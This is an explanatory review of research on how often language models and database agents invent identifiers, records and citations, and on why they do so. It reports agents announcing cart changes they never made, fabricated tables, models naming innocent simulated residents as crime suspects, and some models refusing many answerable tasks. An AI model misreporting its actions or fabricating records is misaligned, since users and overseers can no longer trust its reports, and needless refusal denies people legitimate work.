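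Some totals in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. For example, the highest distinct rate is 52.5% in the text but 55.0% in the table, for Sonnet in the end-to-end setting. The tables are the better source because they break the results down by model and setting.

#### What the invented codes looked like

According to the paper's tables, between 96% and 99% of the distinct non-existent codes were malformed, meaning that they broke SNOMED CT's format rules, although the figure in its conclusion is one third. In most settings, more than 99% of the malformed codes had a wrong check digit. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the mention setting, where 27% had an invalid marker for the type of entry.

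A format check would therefore have removed almost all of these codes without a lookup. That share is surprisingly high, since a random last digit would be correct one time in ten. This may be because guesses with a correct check digit often matched some other concept and so counted as real codes.

Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes in the three memory settings were real but retired. The non-existence rates can't include all of these, because for GPT-5.2 in the end-to-end setting, malformed codes (18.7%) and retired codes (4.6%) add up to more than the 19.5% that did not exist. A retired code therefore often counts as existing in these results, although it may be useless to a hospital.

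The three models also made different kinds of mistakes. Opus and Sonnet tended to make up numbers that looked like SNOMED CT codes or give outdated codes, while GPT-5.2's rate includes real codes it gave from LOINC and other vocabularies. The models also wrote codes for about a dozen SNOMED CT extensions that do not exist.

The same phrases led every model to invent codes. Most were short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCH, MCV and RDW, which describe red blood cells. A correct code was usually available. Born and colleagues checked the 100 phrases with the most invented codes in each setting where the models found the phrases themselves, and between 50% and 81% of them had a code in the reference annotations. Models invented codes only slightly more often for rare concepts than for common ones, with a correlation of −0.04 between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes.

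#### The effect of supplying the phrases

All three models invented codes at a higher rate when they were given the phrases than in the mention setting, even though they no longer had to find the phrases themselves. The distinct rate rose from 28% to 38% for GPT-5.2, from 25% to 34% for Opus and from 35% to 53% for Sonnet. This is probably because the model had to give a code for every phrase on the list, whereas a model that picks its own phrases can skip a difficult one.

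The comparison with the end-to-end setting is less clear. There, supplying the phrases doubled GPT-5.2's distinct rate, but the rates for Opus and Sonnet fell, so the paper's general conclusion that supplied phrases make hallucination worse holds only for some comparisons. The end-to-end prompt also allowed a row of zeros when the model was uncertain, which the other two memory settings did not.

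Models gave real but wrong codes more often than invented ones. With supplied phrases, Opus gave the expected code 45% of the time, a non-existent code 14% of the time, and a real but wrong code the remaining 41%. Sonnet gave a real but wrong code 42% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 56% of the time.

These accuracy figures should be read with caution. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for coding clinical text, and they used that system to re-annotate the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the automatic annotations, including some valid ones. The researchers acknowledge that the result favours their own product. A general model may lose points for choosing a reasonable code that is slightly broader or narrower than the product's. The existence figures are more reliable because whether a code is in the US release doesn't depend on the annotations,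 although the annotations did determine which phrases the models received in the first setting.

### Choosing from retrieved codes

Retrieval removed almost all invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and Opus and Sonnet produced one each, so a model can still write a code that isn't among its candidates.

However, the models also recovered a smaller share of the annotated phrases than in the mention setting. This share, called recall, fell from 55% to 25% for Opus, from 45% to 23% for GPT-5.2 and from 32% to 25% for Sonnet. Precision, the share of a model's answers that were right, fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%.

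Besides using retrieval, the model now found the phrases in one step and chose codes in another, and it could answer with zeros if no candidate fitted. The search compared each phrase with the official concept names and returned five candidates, a number that Born and colleagues did not try to optimise. If the correct code was not among them, the model had no good choice. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so the loss could come from the search, the model's choice of code or the new procedure.

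The size of the loss is also uncertain. A third measure, which scores how much the labelled text overlaps with the reference, improved for every model and rose from 9.0% to 14.6% for Opus. Oddly, Opus had a recall of 55% when it had to find the phrases itself but an accuracy of only 45% when it was given them all. Recall in the mention setting may have counted phrases that Opus found but coded wrongly. If so, the drop to 25% would partly reflect a stricter count.

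A larger comparison supports the finding on invented codes. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on codes from the International Classification of Primary Care, with search results in the prompt. Most models invented almost no codes. The paper suggests that the search results were the reason, but it did not test the models without them.

### Chemical and materials databases

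A web search is less useful than a list of candidates from the database itself. In *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, Sze and Hassoun (2025) gave GPT-4o eight typical research tasks involving PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds. The model could search the web but had no tool for querying PubChem. For comparison, they did each task by hand on PubChem's website.

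None of the eight direct requests produced the complete answer. Three produced part of it, such as seven of the 14 drugs that act on a particular gene. In another task, GPT-4o had to list compounds similar in three-dimensional shape to losartan, a blood pressure drug. It named none of the 28 compounds on the reference list, and it gave wrong PubChem numbers for two of the compounds it did name, candesartan and olmesartan.

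Sze and Hassoun don't report whether those wrong numbers belonged to other compounds. PubChem identifiers are plain integers, such as 3961 for losartan, so a wrong number can easily be another compound's identifier. The study therefore gives no rate of fabricated identifiers.

It does contain a clear case of fabricated records. The researchers asked for laboratory results on all compounds that share a certain chemical structure. GPT-4o first told them to look on the PubChem website, but when they reworded the request, it produced a table of made-up numbers. It did better when they asked only for the web address of a PubChem query, which they then ran themselves. This worked in three of the five tasks for which PubChem offers such queries. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of hackathon projects, reports that models working with the Materials Project, a materials database, also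 did better when they wrote a query than when they wrote the material identifiers themselves.

A false identifier in the question can also lead to a fabricated record. For *AGAPI-Agents*, Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about materials that are not in JARVIS-DFT, a database of calculated material properties. Some questions named an entry that doesn't exist, such as JVASP-999999, and others named a chemically implausible compound. The platform's default model is GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Without tools, the system invented values in eight of the 30 cases (27%). Another nine replies contained neither a value nor a clear refusal, so the rate depends partly on how one classifies them. With database tools, the system invented a value once, but 12 replies were unclear.

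### Genes, proteins and metabolites

For most biological databases, researchers have measured only how often a model gives the correct identifier. When a correct answer exists, every invented identifier is wrong, so the error rate is an upper limit on the rate of invention. The rate of invention may be far lower, because a wrong answer can be a real identifier that belongs to another record.

These upper limits are very high. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) gave models the names of all 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of disease signs, and asked for the codes. GPT-4o gave the correct code for 8.8% of the terms and Llama 3.1 405B for 9.3%. On 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell, they were correct for 17.8% and 16.7%, respectively.

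Hier and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how many of the wrong phenotype codes were fabricated and how many belonged to other terms. The codes have seven digits, and under 0.2% of the ten million possible combinations belong to a term, so nearly all random guesses would be fabricated. But models don't guess at random, and their wrong answers may be close to codes they have seen.

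Translating between databases is even harder. *MetaBench* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,000 questions about metabolites, the small molecules that cells produce and consume. The models had to convert identifiers between three databases, or convert between identifiers and names. Without external tools, every model was right less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.87%, and GPT-5 reached 0.47%. These models ran with their reasoning modes off. In one example, 11 models had to find the counterpart of HMDB0004148 in another database, KEGG. None succeeded from memory, but all did with a web search.

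Web access made a similar difference for genes. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to convert 100 identifiers from the genome database Ensembl into gene symbols in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. It was wrong 99% of the time from memory and right 99% of the time with web access. Gene symbols are short and resemble one another, so many of the wrong answers were probably symbols for other real genes.

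The kind of identifier matters for proteins as well. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes models that received extra training on pairs of names and identifiers. Gene symbols often resemble protein names, so a model can partly work them out, and after training on these pairs a model could also match ones it had not seen. The same method failed on unseen pairs from the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology, whose numbers have no connection with the names and so have to be memorised.

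### Billing codes

The German billing study counted both invented codes and real codes used for the wrong procedure. Without background material, GPT-5 made 105 such errors in 100 reports. It made 51 with the official catalogue, and between two and eight with coding rules, example phrases or everything combined.

GPT-5 wrote between 27 and 94 non-existent codes per 100 reports when it answered from memory, a range inferred from the study's totals. It wrote 94 such codes over all 500 answers. The four versions with background material had 67 errors of both kinds combined, so at least 27 of the 94 must come from the version without any. Lehmann and colleagues ran this test in August and September 2025, on a single type of operation.

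The evidence on other billing codes is weaker. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) gives a rate of 9% for GPT-4 on ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and 18% with more random output. GPT-4 is an old model, and the paper uses it as a comparison for its own coding system. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* gives examples instead of a rate. A model trained further on dental codes invented plausible ones such as CDT-K0409, while a version without that training often presented diagnostic codes as procedure codes.

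### Newer models

None of these measurements covers the current generation of models. The newest Claude model tested from memory is Opus 4.7. Ma and colleagues tested it in their work on research agents and found three identifiers in 30 drug records that did not lead to any entry. Each record held several identifiers, so the rate per identifier was below 10%.

The most recent result for an OpenAI model comes from *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which examined 300 references on the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and related conditions. It classed 27% of GPT-5.3's references as fabricated, compared with 50% for Grok-4 and 8% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates are for whole references, and a fabricated reference can contain a working identifier. DeepSeek-V3 is older than GPT-5.3 but had a much lower rate, which suggests that one can't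 estimate a current model's rate from its release date.

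## How often do agents with database tools invent identifiers?

An agent with database access can read identifiers instead of recalling them, but it often has to supply one before it has read anything. In a May 2026 experiment on simulated factories, 43% of an agent's tool calls contained an invented identifier, and the true share may have been as high as 81%. Both figures are far above the 11% to 19% of SNOMED CT codes that models invented when working from memory. However, the two tests differ in difficulty, because SNOMED CT is a public vocabulary that models can learn in training, while the factories' codes existed only in the simulation.

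Other studies of agents with databases count broader categories of error, such as false product descriptions or wrongly accused suspects. The share of these errors that involves fabricated identifiers is unknown.

### The manufacturing experiment

Chethan, who works at Siemens, simulated a warehouse and five factories, which made aircraft parts, medicines, car parts, electronics and drinks. After simulating 30 days at each site, Chethan put 12 questions about it to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Each question called for a different tool, such as one that ranks the causes of defects or one that traces material to its supplier.

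Chethan ran each of the 72 questions once under each of two conditions, at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. In the free-text condition, a tool's definition gave the name, type and description of each parameter, and the model could enter any string. In the enumerated condition, the parameters accepted only values from a list of valid codes.

| Parameters | Invented identifier | Empty result | Correct result |
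|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |
| Enumerated | 0 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

The second row shows zero because the software blocks any value that isn't on the list. A model that constantly invents codes would also score zero.

Chethan sorted the 31 invented identifiers into three kinds:

- **Plausible synonyms (18).** The model turned a station's name into something that looks like a code. For S1, the machining station, it wrote "CNC-Bay-1" or "CNC-Machining", and for S6 it wrote "Main-Assembly".
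- **Generic names (9).** These would suit many factories but didn't exist in this one, such as "Line-1", "Station-A" and "Cell-3".
- **Invented codes (4).** The model imitated a coding scheme. It wrote SUP-TORAY-02 for a supplier whose code was SUP-CF-TORAY-01.

For the 18 synonyms, the model had apparently identified the station the user meant and lacked only its code. A person reading the log could correct most of these at a glance, but the generic names don't indicate which station was meant.

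The number of invented identifiers ranged from four in the warehouse to six at the medicine and drinks plants, out of 12 calls each. Such small differences could easily be chance. By type of tool, the share was highest for quality and materials, at half of the calls, and lowest for engineering changes, at three of 12. One of the two engineering questions asked about the "latest" change, and the expected call contained only a time period. The tool also had an optional parameter for a change number, which the model presumably filled in.

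### What the empty results mean

The 43% figure depends on how one classifies the 27 calls that returned nothing. Chethan does not define an empty result from a valid query as a hallucination, and counts these calls separately in the results table. But Chethan later attributes all 27 to invented identifiers that matched no rows. If that is right, 58 of the 72 calls (81%) contained an invented identifier.

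Two details support the higher figure. First, the same questions about the same data returned results every time when the parameters were enumerated, so missing data can't explain the empty results in the free-text condition. Second, some free-text calls are unaccounted for. Three of the tools analyse production, and all 18 questions for them named a station whose code the model had never received. Chethan counts eight invented identifiers among these calls. Only three calls in the whole free-text condition contained a correct identifier, so at least seven of the 18 contained neither a correct identifier nor one he counted as invented. Those calls most likely contained invented identifiers that he didn't count.

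But the 81% is probably too high. Two of the 12 questions already contained the code, such as work order WO-001, so the model only had to copy it. These two questions account for 12 calls across the six sites, assuming that the adapted questions also gave the code. Going by Chethan's description, none of these calls is among the 14 correct results. Eleven of the correct results came from tools without an identifier parameter, and in the other three the model reused a code from an earlier site that happened to be valid. The paper doesn't explain what went wrong in the 12 calls. The model may have altered the code it was given or invented a value for another parameter, or the query may have failed for a different reason.

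The rate also depends on which calls are counted in the denominator. Two of the listed tools take no identifier, so their 12 calls could not contain an invented one. The table shows the rate under four ways of counting.

| What counts as an invention | Calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chethan's count, all tools | 31 of 72 | 43% |
| Chethan's count, only tools that take an identifier | 31 of 60 | 52% |
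| The same 31 plus empty results, except where the question gave the code | 46 of 72 | 64% |
| The same 31 plus all empty results | 58 of 72 | 81% |

The third row assumes that all 12 calls with a supplied code were among the empty results.

#### How far the figure applies elsewhere

The 43% is the rate at which this model guessed in the free-text condition, where it had no list of valid values, no tool for listing the stations and only one scored call per question. That condition is realistic only for some systems. Chethan calls it realistic because many agents receive tool definitions without a list of valid values, but a working agent can often run a broader query first, read the codes in the result and try again.

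The effective sample is also smaller than 72 calls. Chethan wrote 12 questions and adapted them to each site, for example by replacing "CNC machining" with "Dispensing" at the medicine plant, and the model kept its conversation history from one site to the next. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 32% to 55%, treats the calls as independent and is therefore probably too narrow. At temperature 0 a repeat would give the same answers, so the experiment can't show whether slightly different wording would have changed them.

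Chethan says the main weakness is that only one model was tested, Qwen3-32B, and expects that models better trained in tool use might invent fewer identifiers. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Products and product descriptions

A shopping agent has an easier task because it can search the catalogue before it names a product. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, tested eight open-weight models of 20 to 35 billion parameters in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a customer with a hidden shopping list. Each model had 150 shopping conversations, plus ten about politically sensitive merchandise that the shop didn't stock. In the 150, every item on the list was available, and every search in the test returned products, so the agents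 nearly always had real products to choose from.

After each conversation, a language model extracted the factual claims from the agent's replies. Software checked claims about prices, stock and totals against the catalogue and the cart, and found 1.1% to 4.5% of them wrong, depending on the agent's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked claims about a product's attributes, such as its material, against the product's catalogue entry. It rejected 5.0% to 6.3% of these claims for six of the models, but 23.6% for GPT-OSS 20B and 25.2% for Qwen3 30B. These rates are averages over conversations, so a conversation with two claims counts as much as one with twenty.

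An invented product would be counted among the rejected attribute claims, along with exaggerated, contradicted and unsupported statements about real products. The paper doesn't count invented products separately, so their rate could be anywhere from zero to the full rate of rejected claims. Its worked example involves a real product: GPT-OSS described liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue called them chewy, and the customer's final cart was still exactly right.

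The attribute rates also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.4 rescored 300 conversations from two of the models, its overall truthfulness scores averaged about five percentage points lower. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde did not compare either judge with human ratings.

*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, based on responses from Meituan, a Chinese commercial platform for restaurants, shopping, travel and other local services. Of 9,391 responses, 3,066 (33%) contained "item hallucination", which covers merchants and products that don't exist as well as false details about real ones. About 12% fell into a second category, unfounded general claims, and the published totals imply that 1,028 responses had both problems.

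The 33% is weak evidence of how often Meituan's system invents a merchant. Zeng and colleagues collected the responses to train a model that detects hallucinations, and don't explain how they selected them. A training set often contains a higher proportion of errors than normal use, because a detector needs enough examples of each kind.

The labels are uncertain as well. People annotated 2,000 responses, and a language model then labelled the data using instructions based on those annotations. Zeng and colleagues report how well such automatic labels match human ones for two other parts of their data set, but not for this one. Other models often disagreed with the labels. The best one without special training, LongCat-Flash-Chat, reached 67% accuracy. A program that called every response clean would do about as well if the test set had the same share of clean responses as the full set. In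 57% of the failures the researchers analysed, a model reported an item hallucination where the labels had none. They attribute this to oversensitive models, but the labelling may have missed some real errors.

### Actions and citations checked against a log

A program can find some inventions in the agent's log without a judge. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde searched this way for "phantom actions", in which an agent announces a change to the cart without having made the corresponding tool call. The rate ranged from 5.0% of announced actions for Qwen3.6 27B to 15.8% for Qwen3 30B, again averaged over conversations. In one case, Qwen3 30B told a customer that it had added a cap and a woollen hat, and the customer replied that the cart hadn't changed. Such a message resembles a fabricated record because the agent reports an entry that the shop's database doesn't contain, although the message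 includes no false identifier.

LibreDB Studio, an open-source database program, applies a similar check to identifiers. Its agent runs read-only queries on a database and then files a report. Each claim in the report must cite the identifier of a query result or a stored description of the database's structure from the same run. The server looks up each citation in the run's log and rejects the report if any citation has no match. The identifiers include long random strings, so a guess has practically no chance of passing.

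Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, collected 8,199 runs of this agent over eleven days. They used 39 open-weight models on a single laptop and one hosted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The server refused 14,008 tool calls, 3,464 of them (25%) because a report's citations didn't match anything in the log.

This comes close to a count of fabricated identifiers, but the log recorded why the server refused a call and not the string the model had cited. An unmatched citation could be an invention, a garbled copy or a real identifier from an earlier run. The 25% is also a share of refused calls, and one run can contribute several refusals when the agent keeps retrying. Calculating how often citations failed would require the number of accepted citations, which is missing. The published total can't be divided among the models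 either, because the log includes the model's name for only 4,951 of the runs.

There is some evidence that the models could copy identifiers correctly. The researchers temporarily recorded the contents of refused calls for two models on two kinds of task. Nine of the 17 resulting examples contained a correct identifier but had the wrong field names or structure. Badly structured reports were also the more common problem overall, with 6,243 refusals. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3 4B, one of the smaller models in the test, completed all 30 runs of its scored set, while several larger models failed in more than half of theirs.

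### Answers about live company data

Most of these databases were simulated or very small, but *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026) used a company's live records from Amazon Web Services, Google Workspace and Okta, a service that manages employee logins. It tested an agent from the authors' employer, Sola Security, on 77 questions about accounts and security settings, such as whether any access policy permits every action on every resource.

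The agent answered 40 questions step by step, checking intermediate results. For the other 37, it adapted a stored example query and ran it in one pass. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, then judged whether each answer contained invented claims about the company or the structure of its data. Each model gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with 1 the best, and the lower score counted. The average was 0.88 for the step-by-step answers and 0.50 for the one-pass answers.

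An answer with a minor problem gets half a point, so an average of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the answers contained an invention. If the judges used only the three permitted scores, the published averages for each group of questions imply that between five and ten of the 40 step-by-step answers lost points, compared with between 19 and 35 of the 37 one-pass answers. The number of fabricated identifiers is unknown because the criterion covers invented account names, wrong counts and nonexistent columns together.

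The low score for one-pass answers may also reflect the judges' errors more than the agent's. Five security experts rated the same answers for correctness, giving the one-pass answers an average of 0.86 and the step-by-step answers 0.81. For the 21 one-pass questions about Amazon Web Services, the experts' average was 0.95, while the score for invented claims was only 0.52. One-pass answers came without a record of the agent's steps, so the judges had less evidence to consult and may have treated true statements as inventions.

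### Late-2026 models and the wrong suspect

The test with the most recent models asks agents to identify people. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, November 2, 2026) simulates about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, along with their phone, bank, vehicle and government records. Sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, investigated cases by querying these records and writing their own analysis programs. Each model attempted 32 tasks once, with 20 minutes per task.

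All 16 models got full marks on three record-matching tasks where the records settled the question, including one on accounts and one on number plates. In five other tasks, the models were asked to identify who had committed a staged crime: a mass shooting, a street shooting, an explosion, a school shooting or an abduction. They had access only to records from the first minutes after the event, which might not be enough to identify anyone. They gained up to 1 point for a correct identity, lost up to 1 point for a wrong one, and scored 0 for declining to answer. The models weren't given these scoring rules, but their documentation encouraged them to decline if the evidence was insufficient.

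No model correctly identified a perpetrator. In the individual scores, 53 of the 80 attempts (66%) received −1, the lowest possible score, for a wrong answer. In another 26 the model declined to answer, and one run ended without an answer file. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna declined all five tasks, which accounts for 20 of the 26. All 53 wrong answers came from the other 12 models, which made 60 attempts.

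Few of these 53 answers are likely to contain fabricated identifiers. The scoring gives the same penalty for an innocent resident's identity as for one that matches nobody, and the paper doesn't separate the two. But its analysis of the logs shows that two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, found their suspects by filtering phone records by place and time, then ranking the remaining people by gun ownership, criminal record and movements after the crime. For the school shooting, this favoured armed adults who had left the area, but the shooter was a student who died at the scene. Suspects found this way are real people in the database, so their identifiers are wrong but not fabricated.

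GPT-6 Luna declined 22 of the 32 tasks, including many that most other models solved. GPT-6 Sol declined 13 and averaged 0.93 on the 19 it answered, the highest average of any model. Semenov and Dorofeev suggest that GPT-6 Sol and some related models are better at detecting when the records don't support an answer, though a general tendency to refuse may also explain some of the refusals. With only one attempt per task, small differences between models mean little.

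### Comparing the rates

| Study | Model | Date | Database | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chethan | Qwen3-32B | May 2026 | Six simulated sites | Tool call with free-text parameters | 43% with an invented identifier, possibly up to 81% |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | Eight open-weight models | 2026 | Test catalogue of 10,000 products | Claim about a product attribute | 5.0–25.2% unsupported |
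| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | The same eight | 2026 | Log of the simulated shop | Announced cart action | 5.0–15.8% without a tool call |
| Zeng and colleagues | Meituan's system, model not named | 2026 | Meituan's merchants and products | Response | 33% with an invented item or a false detail |
| Bozoğlan and colleagues | 39 open-weight models and one hosted model | September 2026 | Log of each run | Refused tool call | 25% with an unmatched citation |
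| Engelberg and colleagues | Sola Security's agent | 2026 | Live company accounts | Answer, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.88 step by step, 0.50 in one pass (1 is best) |
| Semenov and Dorofeev | 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | Simulated city records | Attempt to name a suspect | 66% with the lowest score, for a wrong or nonexistent identity |

Only the first row counts nonexistent identifiers as a separate category, so an average of the column would mix them with other kinds of error. The table also has no rate of fabricated identifiers for models from late 2026, because the only test of such models doesn't report one.

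The studies also use different units, which changes the rate as it did for the online shop's order lookups. Suppose the shop's agent makes ten tool calls in a conversation, and one contains a made-up order number. The server refuses that call and another that lacks a required field. The agent's only reply to the customer makes four claims, one of them based on the made-up number. The rate is then 10% of tool calls, 50% of refused calls, 25% of claims and 100% of responses. Converting between these rates requires the number of calls, refusals and claims in each conversation, which the studies mostly don't publish.

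The agents also had different opportunities to invent something. Chethan's model needed codes that it couldn't look up, while the shopping agents could search a catalogue that contained everything on the customer's list. A shop's agent is more like the shopping agents if it can search by customer name, and more like Chethan's model if its only tool requires an order number, so the same model could have a low rate in one shop and a high rate in another.

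## Why does a model produce an identifier it does not have?

A language model writes an identifier one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process checks the string against the database. The model can learn what a station code or an order number looks like without learning which ones exist. Whether it writes a plausible string or says that it doesn't know depends on its training and on the text it has received. The evidence for the effect of training is mostly indirect. There is more direct evidence that missing input matters, because the model in a travel-booking system invented whole tables of flights only when it had not received the table it needed.

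### Writing an identifier piece by piece

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose a model is writing a failure code for the simulated aircraft-parts plant and has reached "BND-VOID-". A running number comes next, so 001, 002 and 003 all get considerable probability. If the plant has only 001 and the software picks 002, the result is a well-formed code for a failure type that doesn't exist. Born and colleagues point out that a conventional classifier can't make this mistake, because it selects from a fixed set of codes instead of assembling one.

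A model can also produce a complete but wrong identifier when it only partly knows the real one. If it gets each digit of a seven-digit number right 90% of the time, provided the earlier digits are right, it gets the whole number right only about 48% of the time (0.9^7). The wrong numbers also have seven digits, and some differ from the real one by a single digit. A reader can usually find the right customer despite a small error in the name, but the same error in a number leads to another record or to none.

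Check digits are harder still, because they depend on every other digit and a single token may contain several digits. To get one right, the model has to memorise the whole number or carry out the formula. This may partly explain why nearly all the invented SNOMED CT codes failed the check-digit test.

### Patterns and arbitrary facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models learn patterns better than isolated facts. The argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training (post-training) that turns them into assistants. The paper shows that a base model will generate errors even if its training text contains none.

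The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Take a set of plausible statements such as "Ms Ortiz's order is 4829173", some valid and the rest errors. A test presents valid statements half the time and randomly chosen errors the other half. The model serves as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in the model's own writing is then at least

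2 × (share of wrong judgements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the model's output and the training text in the share of statements above the threshold. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, and |V|/|E| is tiny when every right order number has millions of wrong alternatives. If the model can't distinguish valid statements from errors, it may misclassify nearly half of them, and the formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for the statements it generates.

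Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the training text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. That share is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

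The exact theorem subtracts a correction for limited data. With δ = 0, a 20% share of one-off birthdays guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

A shop's private order numbers normally appear in no training data, so a model has nothing to recall. Rarity in training data is a weaker explanation for invented public identifiers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, acknowledges that models often invent references to publications even though such references tend to appear in many places. It suggests that a neural network stores these details less reliably than a database does. In Born and colleagues' study, rarity also explained little of how often models invented SNOMED CT codes, but the study estimated each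 code's frequency from hospital summaries, which may differ from the models' training data.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

An assistant could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues note that such a system is easy to build from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, if it declines any question these can't answer. They argue that real assistants guess largely because of how developers score them.

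Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and model versions, so they may end up selecting for models that guess.

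OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

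*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) If an agent has a 5% chance of guessing Ms Ortiz's order number, a guess is worth 0.05 points under ordinary scoring. With a threshold of 0.9, it costs an average of 8.5 points.

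For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple method for reducing errors: a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the method raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

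The experiment confirms that accuracy scores discourage a technique that reduces false answers. It involved no training on the new scores, so it can't show that the old ones caused the guessing. Stating the rule didn't stop the guessing either. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the double-answer measure, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

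#### Evidence from training

The incentive to guess is weaker for identifiers than for most benchmark questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises four other popular benchmarks on the same grounds and notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. A random guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, but among 9 million order numbers it earns practically nothing and so barely beats abstaining. The argument covers identifiers only if models learn a general habit of answering from questions where guessing raises the score and carry it over to questions where it barely helps. The paper proposes that this happens.

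Rewarding models for admitting they don't know an answer can make them guess less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This result does not show how the models came to guess in the first place.

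Naboulsi compared base and post-trained versions of the same open-weight models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but reduced it in the three original base models. The difference between these two effects was 47.8 percentage points across 12 model versions and 41.5 points across 15.

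Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer, so length doesn't explain the result. The originally registered analysis found a smaller difference of 12.6 points.

Another part of the experiment went against the incentive account. Some questions had a well-known source, some an obscure one, and some none at all. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that can't find a source should behave the same way whether the source is obscure or doesn't exist, while a model rewarded for fabricating should treat the two cases differently. The incentive account predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but this pattern did not appear. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be the cause but that the study doesn't prove it, because a model trained to follow instructions could also supply sources when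 users ask for them. Such a model might fill in a required order number for the same reason, though the study didn't include tool calls.

### Signals that an answer is missing

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, must always produce a next token and has no internal representation of what information it has or lacks. Where its training text is sparse, it produces whatever fits the pattern. On this view, rewards may change how often false answers appear but do not remove the cause.

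Their evidence comes from their own experiments with an external checker, which compares a model's claims with a structured knowledge base and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. The checker prevented all false answers in their tests, but it would do so whatever caused them, so the result doesn't show whether the cause is architecture or incentives. The claim that a transformer can't withhold an answer is also too strong, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to produce such phrases, but argue that a model has no internal basis for deciding when to use them.

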